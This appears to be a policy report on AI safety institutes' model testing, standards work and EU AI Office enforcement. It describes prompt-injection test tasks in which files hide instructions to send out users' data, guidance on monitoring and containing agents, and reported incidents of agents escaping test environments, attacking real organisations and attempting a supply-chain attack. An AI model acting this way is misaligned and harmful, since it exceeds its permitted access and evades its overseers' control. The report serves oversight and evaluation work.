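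On the overall scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On the cyber scale, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

The results for safeguards were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so these results show how easily people can misuse the model without removing them.

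In the United States, CAISI has tested how far China's best models trail America's and what people risk by adopting them. In 2025 it announced that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, and might pose risks to national security. A government that evaluates a rival's products has an interest in the results, but there are some reasons to trust CAISI's. For its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it committed to a set of benchmarks beforehand. It placed the model about eight months behind the frontier, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report suggested about two. It also reported a result in DeepSeek's favor, that V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

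AISI, the British institute, tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks and found that they matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The four-month gap that CAISI found for GLM-5.2 falls within that range. The two institutes later jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

### Who builds the tests, and who only runs them

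The British and American institutes both build tests, but they also use tools made elsewhere. CAISI's agents ran on Inspect, a testing framework that AISI had made public, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench. Adopting an outside tool is often sensible, but an institute that builds tests, unlike one that only adopts them, can write a new task when the old ones become too easy and decide how to score it.

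The Network has run three joint testing exercises, which are the best evidence of who can do this. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. The second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and the safety of models in different languages, and Singapore ran all the language tests on its own platform. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, and the US did not take part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which appeared in November 2026, found no published exercise after the third.

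*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in detail. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity. Singapore's part tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as submitting an application under a fake identity. Others were innocent, but a file contained hidden instructions to send the user's data or money to a stranger. A third group contained ordinary traps, such as a password in one of a batch of tweets the model was asked to post.

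As agents, the larger model passed an average of 46% of the tasks across languages and the smaller one 23%, whereas the best results in the earlier exercise, which used conversational tasks, reached about 99%. Failing a task didn't always mean behaving dangerously, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, in some tasks, couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A pass could also be misleading, because agents sometimes copied a hidden instruction as ordinary text, apparently without noticing that it was an instruction.

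The organisers cared more about the method than the scores, and the results about the method were clearer. Two further models acted as judges, and people marked the same records. The better judge disagreed with the human markers in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. The judges were usually too lenient. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an institute that relied on automatic scoring would get its least reliable results in languages where it probably has the fewest staff able to spot the errors.

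The members divided the work unevenly. Singapore ran the main tests, wrote the guide for human markers and led the analysis. France tried a different model and a different prompt for the judges. South Korea varied the size of the model and a setting that controls randomness in its answers. Larger models generally did better, but the randomness made no significant difference. In the cybersecurity part, the EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* uses the office as its example of "execution without design", meaning it ran tests that others had designed.

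Kenya's institute designed the ten scam tasks, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Canada is rich, so money alone can't explain who runs the tests. The records don't show whether either institute wanted a different role.

The remaining institute, Japan's, had said by 2024 that it would do no research and development of its own. In the third exercise it helped check Singapore's marking of the English results, and since only Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs, Japan must have run models in at least one exercise. An institute can run other people's tests without developing any, so the 2024 statement may still be true of development, but it understates what the institute does.

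A joint exercise can be a useful start for an institute that wants to build tests. South Korea's and Singapore's institutes followed up the third joint exercise with their own study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), on a topic that came from something they had noticed during the exercise. They used 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee, to look for leaks that happen without an attacker. Both institutes contributed equally.

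### Does a test of the model say much about harm?

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that testing a model apart from its use reveals little about the harm it will do. The same model can power a homework helper, a medical advice line and a fraudster's phone script. Whether it hurts anyone depends on who uses it, what the surrounding product allows, and whether somebody catches its mistakes, none of which a test of the model alone can measure. A well-designed product might prevent a model with alarming scores from doing damage, while a model with excellent scores might still give bad advice to people who are too ill to question it.

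For everyday harms this seems largely right. The usual reply is that the institutes were mainly worried about rare, severe harms, where an attacker may lack an ability that a model could supply. If a model can't help to make a biological weapon even under the most favourable conditions, the product it is built into doesn't much matter. A well-conducted test of the model alone can then rule out a danger, at least for a while.

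That reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because it works only while models fail the tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the institute's hardest cyber range so far, which has stronger defences than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models broke through in every completed run. A year earlier, AISI had reported that frontier models still struggled with multi-stage attacks. Once a model passes the hardest test available, its makers can no longer argue that it lacks the ability, and the questions about use apply again. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result doesn't show how the model would do against a company whose staff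 were trying to stop it.

A second reply is that evidence from real use arrives only after release, when the model may already have hurt people. A government that wants a warning before then has to accept an artificial test. This is a good reason to test early, but it doesn't make the test more realistic.

The institutes have in practice conceded part of the objection. AISI acknowledges that its evaluations "do not capture all factors" behind real-world impact. It has added studies of people to its tests of models, including the comparison of novices with and without AI help, and randomised trials on emotional dependence. It has also begun to study use directly, and in 2026 it analysed 177,000 tools made for AI agents to find out what people were using agents to do. The US center is moving in a similar direction, and NIST has published draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what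 people can do. None of this work tracks a particular model's use in hospitals or schools and counts the people it harms, which is closer to what the objection calls for.

More realistic tests are also riskier, because an agent with working tools can use them on the wrong target. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that its agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI has since tightened the security of its test environment, but says it has more work to do.

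Tests may also need to happen earlier. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warned that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A test shortly before release comes too late if the developer has already been using the model internally for months.

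## Guidelines and standards: from advice to agreed specification

AISI gave that warning in a paper about what developers should do. AISI offered to work with them on good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and said it was not trying to mandate anything. Institutes publish a good deal of material like this, and people tend to call all of it "standards work". The phrase covers four different things:

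- A *research finding* is a result about how something behaves. It may change what careful people do, but it contains no instructions.
- A *guideline* is published advice on good practice that nobody is obliged to follow. One agency can write it alone.
- A *standard* is a specification that a recognised standards body has agreed. The main ones for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private organisations in which national delegations have equal votes. Companies can still ignore the result.
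- A *standard with legal consequences* may have exactly the same text, but a law refers to it, so a company that departs from it has something to lose or to prove.

Fort (2024) notes in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that most standards stay voluntary until policymakers cite them in regulation. A contract can also make a standard binding on a seller, by letting the buyer refuse to pay for a product that doesn't meet it.

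### How to run an evaluation, from finding to law

AISI found that a better scaffold raises a model's score, which means a score reflects the tester's effort as well as the model's ability. This research finding doesn't establish how much effort is enough for other testers. NIST has published similar research on statistics. In AI 800-3, a report from early 2026, NIST argued that evaluators get more valid results if they use an explicit statistical model in their analysis. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, the report favours generalized linear mixed models, which can measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely than the simpler methods most evaluators use. These models are closely related to the item response model that CAISI used to rank GLM-5.2.

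The Network then began to turn findings into advice. Its members met in San Diego in late 2025, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what they agreed on. They agreed that evaluators should decide whether to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use, adjust the prompts and settings to match, and report what they did to draw out the model's ability. They did not settle how much of a limited budget should go into drawing out that ability.

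NIST was writing a guideline on the same subject, called AI 800-2. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US center offered a draft for "voluntary adoption" and asked for comments by the end of March 2026. The Network built on it in the guidance it completed in July. AISI describes that guidance as advice for third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, refining over several rounds how they elicit a model's abilities, and keeping proper logs. Evaluators can still publish scores without following this advice.

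There is much less to report about agreed standards. NIST's 2024 plan for international work on AI standards listed shared testing methods among the subjects that were urgent and ready for standardisation, but it listed some protocols, such as those for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), as needing more study first. A 2026 NIST report still lists testing methods among the subjects that urgently need standardisation. A standard could specify, for example, the minimum a tester must do to draw out a model's abilities before claiming to have measured them. Customers and regulators could then tell a serious test from a casual one without reading the logs.

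The EU is developing harmonised standards to support its AI Act, which requires evaluations of some models. China acted sooner but more narrowly. By 2024 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, had published requirements for testing the outputs of generative AI systems, and Fort mentions a draft standard with tests that a model must pass before a company can register it. According to Araujo and colleagues, the TC260 text covers ethnic discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. For deception, self-replication and biological weapons, its only instruction is that companies "pay close attention", with no particular measures required. A government can evidently tie a law to a testing standard while the science is young, but China did so mainly for outputs that censors already knew how to recognise.

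### Developing standards and setting them

Araujo and colleagues distinguish *developing* a standard, which means identifying good practice and writing it up as standardised guidance, from *setting* one, which means helping to turn that guidance into "actionable, often enforceable rules". In 2024 they thought the American and European bodies had the most concrete plans to set standards.

Their line between developing and setting standards is a little blurred. They discuss NIST's publications under setting, but concede that these only began the process and did not really set standards yet. They also say that some of the Japanese institute's work "may qualify" as setting, although it produced voluntary guidance for companies. And they use "setting" for both agreement in a standards body and legal force, which come from different people. A stricter reading seems more useful: an institute develops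 a standard when it writes something that others might adopt, and sets one when its own decision makes the text official. By that test, the British, American, Japanese and Singaporean institutes develop AI standards but do not set them.

Britain's AISI used to keep more distance from formal standards. In 2024 the UK left standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, while AISI contributed evaluation methods and Inspect. AISI moved closer to standards work in its October 2026 paper. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI expects to play "a key role" in that work, though it still describes its part as contributing expertise to an industry-wide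 effort.

The American center has "Standards" in its name, and AI 800-2 is a good example of how it develops them. SP 2400-102, a November 2026 draft from its parent agency, NIST, classifies attacks on AI systems and includes a glossary. NIST (2026) says the terms are "meant to inform other standards". Other organizations mostly set those standards, because the United States leaves the lead in standards to the private sector. A government laboratory can supply a draft and send experts to the committee, but industry makes much of the decision.

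In April 2024 Japan's institute published a "crosswalk" between the country's AI guidelines for business and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary process from 2023 for making AI systems more trustworthy. A crosswalk matches the items in one document with those in another, so a company that already follows the Japanese guidelines can see how much of the American framework it has covered. Araujo and colleagues, who also credit the institute with the business guidelines, call this less ambitious than the American and European work. A crosswalk is still useful, and it is cheap to produce because it requires no laboratory.

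Singapore's institute is working at an earlier stage. In 2026 it published a paper on how to test a whole AI system, including the software and tools around the model. The paper recommends using realistic test environments and representative data, and measuring how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself. This partly answers the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection. The Network had listed how to test whole systems as an open question in February, when AISI reported that the field had not yet agreed on good practice. A formal standard would be premature, and Singapore's paper is best read as a proposal for a future guideline.

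### Two American guidelines from autumn 2026

Two American documents, from October and November 2026, use "super intelligence", or SI, where NIST used to write "artificial intelligence", in line with the center's new name. In these documents, an "SI agent" is a generative model with software that gives it tools and lets it act on its own, which describes many products already on sale.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The US center at NIST wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and a security center at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service.

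The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside is affected. If a criminal hides an instruction in a web page and the agent obeys it, that is not primarily a control incident, because someone directed the agent. The actions AISI agents took against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation in 2026 would probably count as a control incident, so the advice is relevant to institutes as well as companies.

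The ten practices follow the course of an incident:

- Prepare: build technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work and are secure.
- Respond: collect and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume.
- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly.

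Much of the detail is ordinary cybersecurity, and the agencies label many items with codes from NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. For instance, agents should have access only to what they need and reach the network through a monitored gateway. Other items would have been unusual in a security manual a few years ago. Developers should limit communication between agents so that they can't coordinate without permission, and pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights. They should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

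This is a guideline and would need more work to become a standard. The agencies tell each organisation to establish its own severity scores for incidents, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. Two companies could therefore follow all ten practices and still disagree about how serious the same escape was. A standards committee would have to agree on a common scale, which would probably take some time.

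The document sets no penalty for companies that ignore the practices. Even "Notify Government", the ninth item on the list, is voluntary. NSA (2026) "strongly encourage[s]" every organisation that uses SI to adopt the practices, a much wider audience than the document's own, but doesn't mention any consequence for refusing. Pressure would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a customer. The US center already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement. That agreement predates the ten practices, but procurement is one place where voluntary advice could become a condition of sale.

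The November document is at an earlier stage. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the US center asked for comments on a first public draft, SP 2400-801, over a 90-day period ending February 22, 2027. Uplift is how much an AI system changes what people can do. AISI's comparison of novices with and without a model was an uplift study.

The draft is most useful to people who run such studies, in government, companies or universities, because the results depend heavily on the design. If the comparison group has a good textbook as well as the internet, the model will seem to add less. If the participants are already trained biologists, the result may not apply to amateurs. Without some agreement on these choices, one developer could report a large uplift and another almost none for equally dangerous models. For now a company can ignore the draft, or write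 to NIST to try to change it. A final version would still be advice unless a law or contract referred to it.

### Faster than ISO, or a rival to it?

Fort, who also co-wrote the first-wave report, makes the most developed case for giving the institutes a larger role in standards. Her main complaint is that the existing system is slow. The ISO and IEC committee for AI, SC 42, can work only on proposals its members have approved. It typically revises a standard every five years, although it may start sooner, and a standard published five years ago would be older than ChatGPT. ISO and IEC also sell most of their standards, which limits who can read them, while the institutes don't depend on that income.

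She argues that the institutes have technical staff, contacts with one another and the standing to bring companies and researchers together. She compares three ways of using them and rates each on how quickly it could respond to change, how widely people would accept it and how much expertise it would have.

| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
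|---|---|---|---|---|
| The governments that signed in Seoul | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul governments | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The members of SC 42, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

These are Fort's judgments rather than measurements, and one of them is inconsistent. She rates the Seoul group's legitimacy as low in her summary, but writes in the main text that its exclusivity "might slightly decrease" its legitimacy. Events have also gone against her second example. The United States wrote its 2026 guidance on incidents with its own intelligence service, which was not a step towards a joint text with Beijing.

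The record since 2024 supports her on speed. The Network went from its discussions in San Diego to finished guidance in well under a year. The American agencies were also quick. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 400 people in May, and the ten practices appeared in October, before NIST had published its report on the workshop. But these are guidelines, which are easier to finish than standards. Some of what the Network agreed on was also uncontroversial, such as the principle that an evaluation needs a clear objective. Participants at its San Diego meeting couldn't agree on how flexible a reporting template should be, and a standard has to settle details like that.

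One objection is that the institutes are duplicating the work of existing standards bodies. ISO and IEC already have a committee for AI, which by August 2024 had published 31 standards and had 35 more in progress. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards that will support the AI Act. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel process could blur responsibility and add bureaucracy. A company selling in several markets might also have to reconcile an institute's advice with a formal standard on the same subject.

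They reply that redundancy can be useful because it adds lines of defence. That is a better argument for testing than for standards. Two institutes that test the same model may catch each other's mistakes, but competing standards for the same test defeat the purpose of having a standard. They also reply that the institutes bring scarce expertise, which is a stronger argument. Fort found that the members of SC 42 were mostly general standards organisations without deep knowledge of AI. They rely on consulting people in their own countries, which gives companies with large standards departments an obvious chance to influence them. An institute could give a national delegation technical advice from someone who doesn't work for a developer.

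But expertise doesn't resolve the complaint about legitimacy. Standards bodies are slow partly because they have to hear many parties and get them to agree. SC 42 had 39 participating members in August 2024, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, while the Network has ten, most of them rich. Anyone can comment in NIST's consultations, but NIST decides what to do with the comments. At ISO, a delegation can vote against the text.

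Fort hopes that countries outside the group would copy its standards anyway, which she calls "the AISI effect". Something similar has already happened on a small scale, when Japan aligned its business guidelines with a voluntary American framework. Japan could easily have declined, but a poorer country whose software firms depend on American customers might end up adopting a standard in practice without having had a say in it. This objection becomes more serious as the institutes' guidelines become more successful.

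It is probably best for the institutes to draft standards and for the standards bodies to decide whether to adopt them. Fort suggests that a small group could draft a standard and then submit it to SC 42. Each country has only one representative body there, so an institute would have to advise that body or get one of its experts nominated to a working group. This would also be easier than turning the institutes into standards bodies, because most of them, including the British one, would need a wider mandate and more staff.

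Agreeing on a standard would still take time, and some guidance would be out of date before a committee had finished with it. The paper describing the ten practices predicts that new technical solutions will keep changing the details. It makes sense to send the committees the parts that change slowly, such as definitions and the contents of an evaluation report, and to keep advice on containing current agents in a guideline that an institute can rewrite in a month. NIST includes the edition year in the serial number of its draft glossary of attacks, which suggests that even definitions may go out of date quickly.

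## The EU AI Office: a regulator in a network of testers

Developers can legally ignore the American advice on control incidents, but developers of powerful models have legal duties in the European Union. The EU AI Office enforces those duties and also represents the EU in the Network. It is the only body in the Network that can start a process that ends in a fine.

### A part of the Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024. The Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not a separate agency. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, defines the Office as the Commission's "function" of supervising AI models and systems, and treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. *Article 88*, as reproduced by Springlex, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules for general-purpose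 models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office.

Officials in the Office therefore ask the questions and arrange the tests, but the Commission imposes any fine. The Commission also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade with the United States. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the US president resented the EU's recent antitrust fines on American technology companies. A fine on an American AI developer would be hard to keep separate from that dispute.

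The EU's legislators wrote in *Recital 162* of the Act that central enforcement would make the best use of the Union's expertise. This is sensible for frontier models, since few member states could assemble a team able to test one. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026) calls a "hybrid enforcement model" in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The Office enforces the bans on harmful uses and the rules on labelling AI content for systems that a company builds on its own model, and for systems inside very large platforms and search engines. For example, the Office oversees a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model, but a national authority usually oversees one that a small firm builds on someone else's model.

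Safety is one part of the Office's work. The European Commission's *European AI Office*, a page from May 2026, lists six units: AI Safety, Regulation and Compliance, Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. The Office also has posts for a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs. Most of the units focus more on getting Europeans to build and use AI than on restricting it.

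The same page lists more than 125 staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave the same figure in autumn 2025, when the Office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year. Either new arrivals barely outnumbered departures, or the Commission hadn't updated its page. The Office grew as enforcement began. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people, and three days later McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two articles may well describe much the same team.

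### From an alert to a fine

The Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission while they are still building them, and must assess and reduce risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. The Commission uses "systemic risk" for risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the time, or others with equivalent impact, so the category largely matches what other institutes call frontier models. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

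To see how enforcement works, suppose a company called Tamarack has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and sells a closed model called Larch in the EU. Larch counts as a model with systemic risk. Tamarack tested it before release and reported nothing alarming.

Some months later, members of the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office, suspect that Larch can break into the software that runs hospital equipment. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give reasons. Nobody has needed any legal power up to this point, and staff at the British or American institute who noticed the same thing could write much the same memo.

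The Office invites Tamarack to a "structured dialogue", as any institute could. Tamarack is evasive. The Commission then uses Article 91 to request the documents that the company must keep, along with any other information it needs to judge compliance. In the request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This is the first step that an institute without powers could not take. It could ask again or complain to its minister, but Tamarack could still withhold its test results.

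Tamarack sends half the documents, so the Office decides to evaluate Larch itself. Article 92 allows this when the company's information is insufficient, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk. Because the panel had raised such a risk, the Office could have gone straight to testing. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

An institute without powers could open an ordinary account and test the version of Larch that customers use, but would need Tamarack's consent to go further. The gap would be much narrower if Tamarack had published the weights, because any institute could then download Larch and test it without permission, as the American center did with GLM-5.2.

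The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules from July 2026, allows extensive compulsory access to models. Testers can ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model, and any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs of the testers' activity, so that it can't read secret test questions off its own servers.

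The tests confirm the danger. A voluntary institute would tell Tamarack and the institute's own government, and might publish a summary. That could well be enough, since few companies want to be known for a model that attacks hospitals. But if Tamarack disputed the findings and kept selling Larch, the institute could do nothing more on its own.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a company comply with its basic duties, take measures to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Ignoring a request is grounds for a fine. Tamarack could also offer its own safety measures during a dialogue, and the Commission could make them binding and close the matter.

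Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only where an evaluation under Article 92 has led to "serious and substantiated concern". It therefore cannot use this power unless somebody has tested the model on its behalf. Oddly, the article attaches no such condition to withdrawal or recall, which are harsher. They need only be necessary and appropriate, although a court would presumably expect good evidence for them too.

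The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety and a company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. If the Office had learned about the hospital software before Larch went on sale, the Commission might have been able to block the release.

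Tamarack ignores the request to make Larch safer, and the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence in annexes. The company can see the documents that the findings cite, with business secrets blacked out. Article 94 also gives it procedural rights from an older EU regulation.

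Under Article 101, a developer can be fined for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act's rules for models, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, failing to carry out a requested measure, or refusing access for an evaluation. A developer therefore can't avoid a fine by obstructing the early stages of an investigation.

If *T* is the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, the most it can pay is

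maximum fine = the larger of 3% × *T* and €15 million.

Tamarack, with a turnover of €10 billion, could be fined up to 3% of that, or €300 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover. When setting the fine, the Commission has to consider how serious the offence was and how long it lasted. Tamarack could then challenge the fine at the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

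The Commission normally has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years from the offence, plus any time the case spends in court.

### What the Office has done since August 2026

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties, and enforcement began that day (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

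The EU had amended the Act shortly before, through the AI Omnibus. According to the Commission, this law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown. The Omnibus did not delay the powers over models, as the law-firm site WSGR Data Advisor (2026) also concluded. In the Commission's online text of the Act, which marks every passage the Omnibus changed, the articles on information requests, evaluations, measures and fines are unmarked.

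An older exception gives developers of models released before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. This exception matters less each month because companies keep replacing those models.

The Commission had prepared developers for a gentle start to enforcement. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of official answers, it called technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It said it would use its powers where talks were not enough.

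The Office nonetheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler found misleading. The Office expected companies to have already worked out whether their models fell under the rules, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

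The EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, would not tell Euractiv which companies received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Such requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

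In October Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, links the requests to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already given the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and used its new power, as the Act intends.

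It isn't clear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and a model in a developer's own laboratory may not be on any market yet. But developers must notify the Commission about the most advanced models while still building them, which suggests that legislators meant the Act to cover at least some of what happens before release. And if a company later sells the same model in the EU, the escape is clearly relevant to the risks it must assess. If the Act applies only once a model is on the market, the Office's powers will begin too late for some of the most worrying accidents so far.

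As of early December 2026, the Office's only known enforcement has been to ask companies questions. That is a modest record, but four months is not long for a procedure with this many stages, and the Office will learn from the answers which companies to test.

The AI Office has also set up ways for others to send it information. People who work with AI developers can report possible violations confidentially. Under *Article 89*, a firm that builds a product on another developer's model has the right to complain about that developer, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. These firms may notice faults that laboratory tests miss, because they see the model in daily use.

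### How advice becomes a way to show compliance

A duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks doesn't specify how many tests to run or what to write down. The EU's main answer so far is a code of practice, which sets out detailed commitments for developers of general-purpose models. According to *Looking Ahead*, an Oxford policy brief (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, all academics, led the drafting and consulted more than 1,000 interested parties. The finished code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

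Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signing the code is attractive because a developer can then rely on it to show that it meets its duties under the Act. If Tamarack had signed, the Office would have checked whether the company was doing what the code describes, which Article 89 expressly includes in the Office's monitoring. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show that it meets them in some other adequate way, which means more explaining and less certainty about the outcome. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, though signing doesn't protect a company that breaks them.

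The code is therefore voluntary, like NIST's guidelines, but it has some of the legal effect of a standard.

The Act also provides for *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. The authorities must then treat the company as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The code is weaker because it only helps a company show that it complies. The legislators intended developers to rely on it until a harmonised standard was available.

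Standards take time to develop. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission tied its proposed delay of the rules for high-risk systems to the readiness of the standards. Developers of frontier models did not have to wait for standards, because the code was ready when their duties began in August 2025.

Work by the other institutes could gain legal weight in Europe by the same route. The Network's 2026 guidance on evaluation, for example, is not binding, but a developer could cite it to the Office as evidence that it had tested a model properly, and a future edition of the code or a harmonised standard could adopt parts of it. A British tester's advice on drawing out a model's abilities might then affect whether a company in California is found to have complied with EU law.

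### Is the Office an AI safety institute?

In September 2024, long before any of these powers took effect, Alex Petropoulos wrote in a heading of the brief for CFG that the Office "is not an AI Safety Institute". In the text below it, Petropoulos concludes more cautiously that the Office's design may make it hard to do an institute's work. Evidence of slow hiring bears more on how well the Office can do that work than on whether it counts as an institute.

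Petropoulos begins with regulatory power, which no other institute had. That is still true, and more so since August. The worry is that AI companies will be less willing to trust a body that enforces the law. The evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents after the summer's incidents, but not enough to satisfy the Office. Such powers may help or hinder a tester overall, but they don't stop the Office from testing. Under Article 93, the Office can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation, so it has to be able to test or find somebody who can.

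The brief also objects that the Office has the broadest scope of any institute and must balance safety against innovation and adoption. This too is still true. Since August the Office has been responsible for chatbots that don't identify themselves and for unlabelled deepfakes, in addition to its programmes for industry and health. But it may be fairer to compare the British institute, AISI, with the Office's AI Safety unit than with the whole Office. AISI also belongs to a department with much wider interests, including economic growth, and is still considered an institute. The unit does, however, have much less of a separate identity than AISI, which has its own name, chair and public reports.

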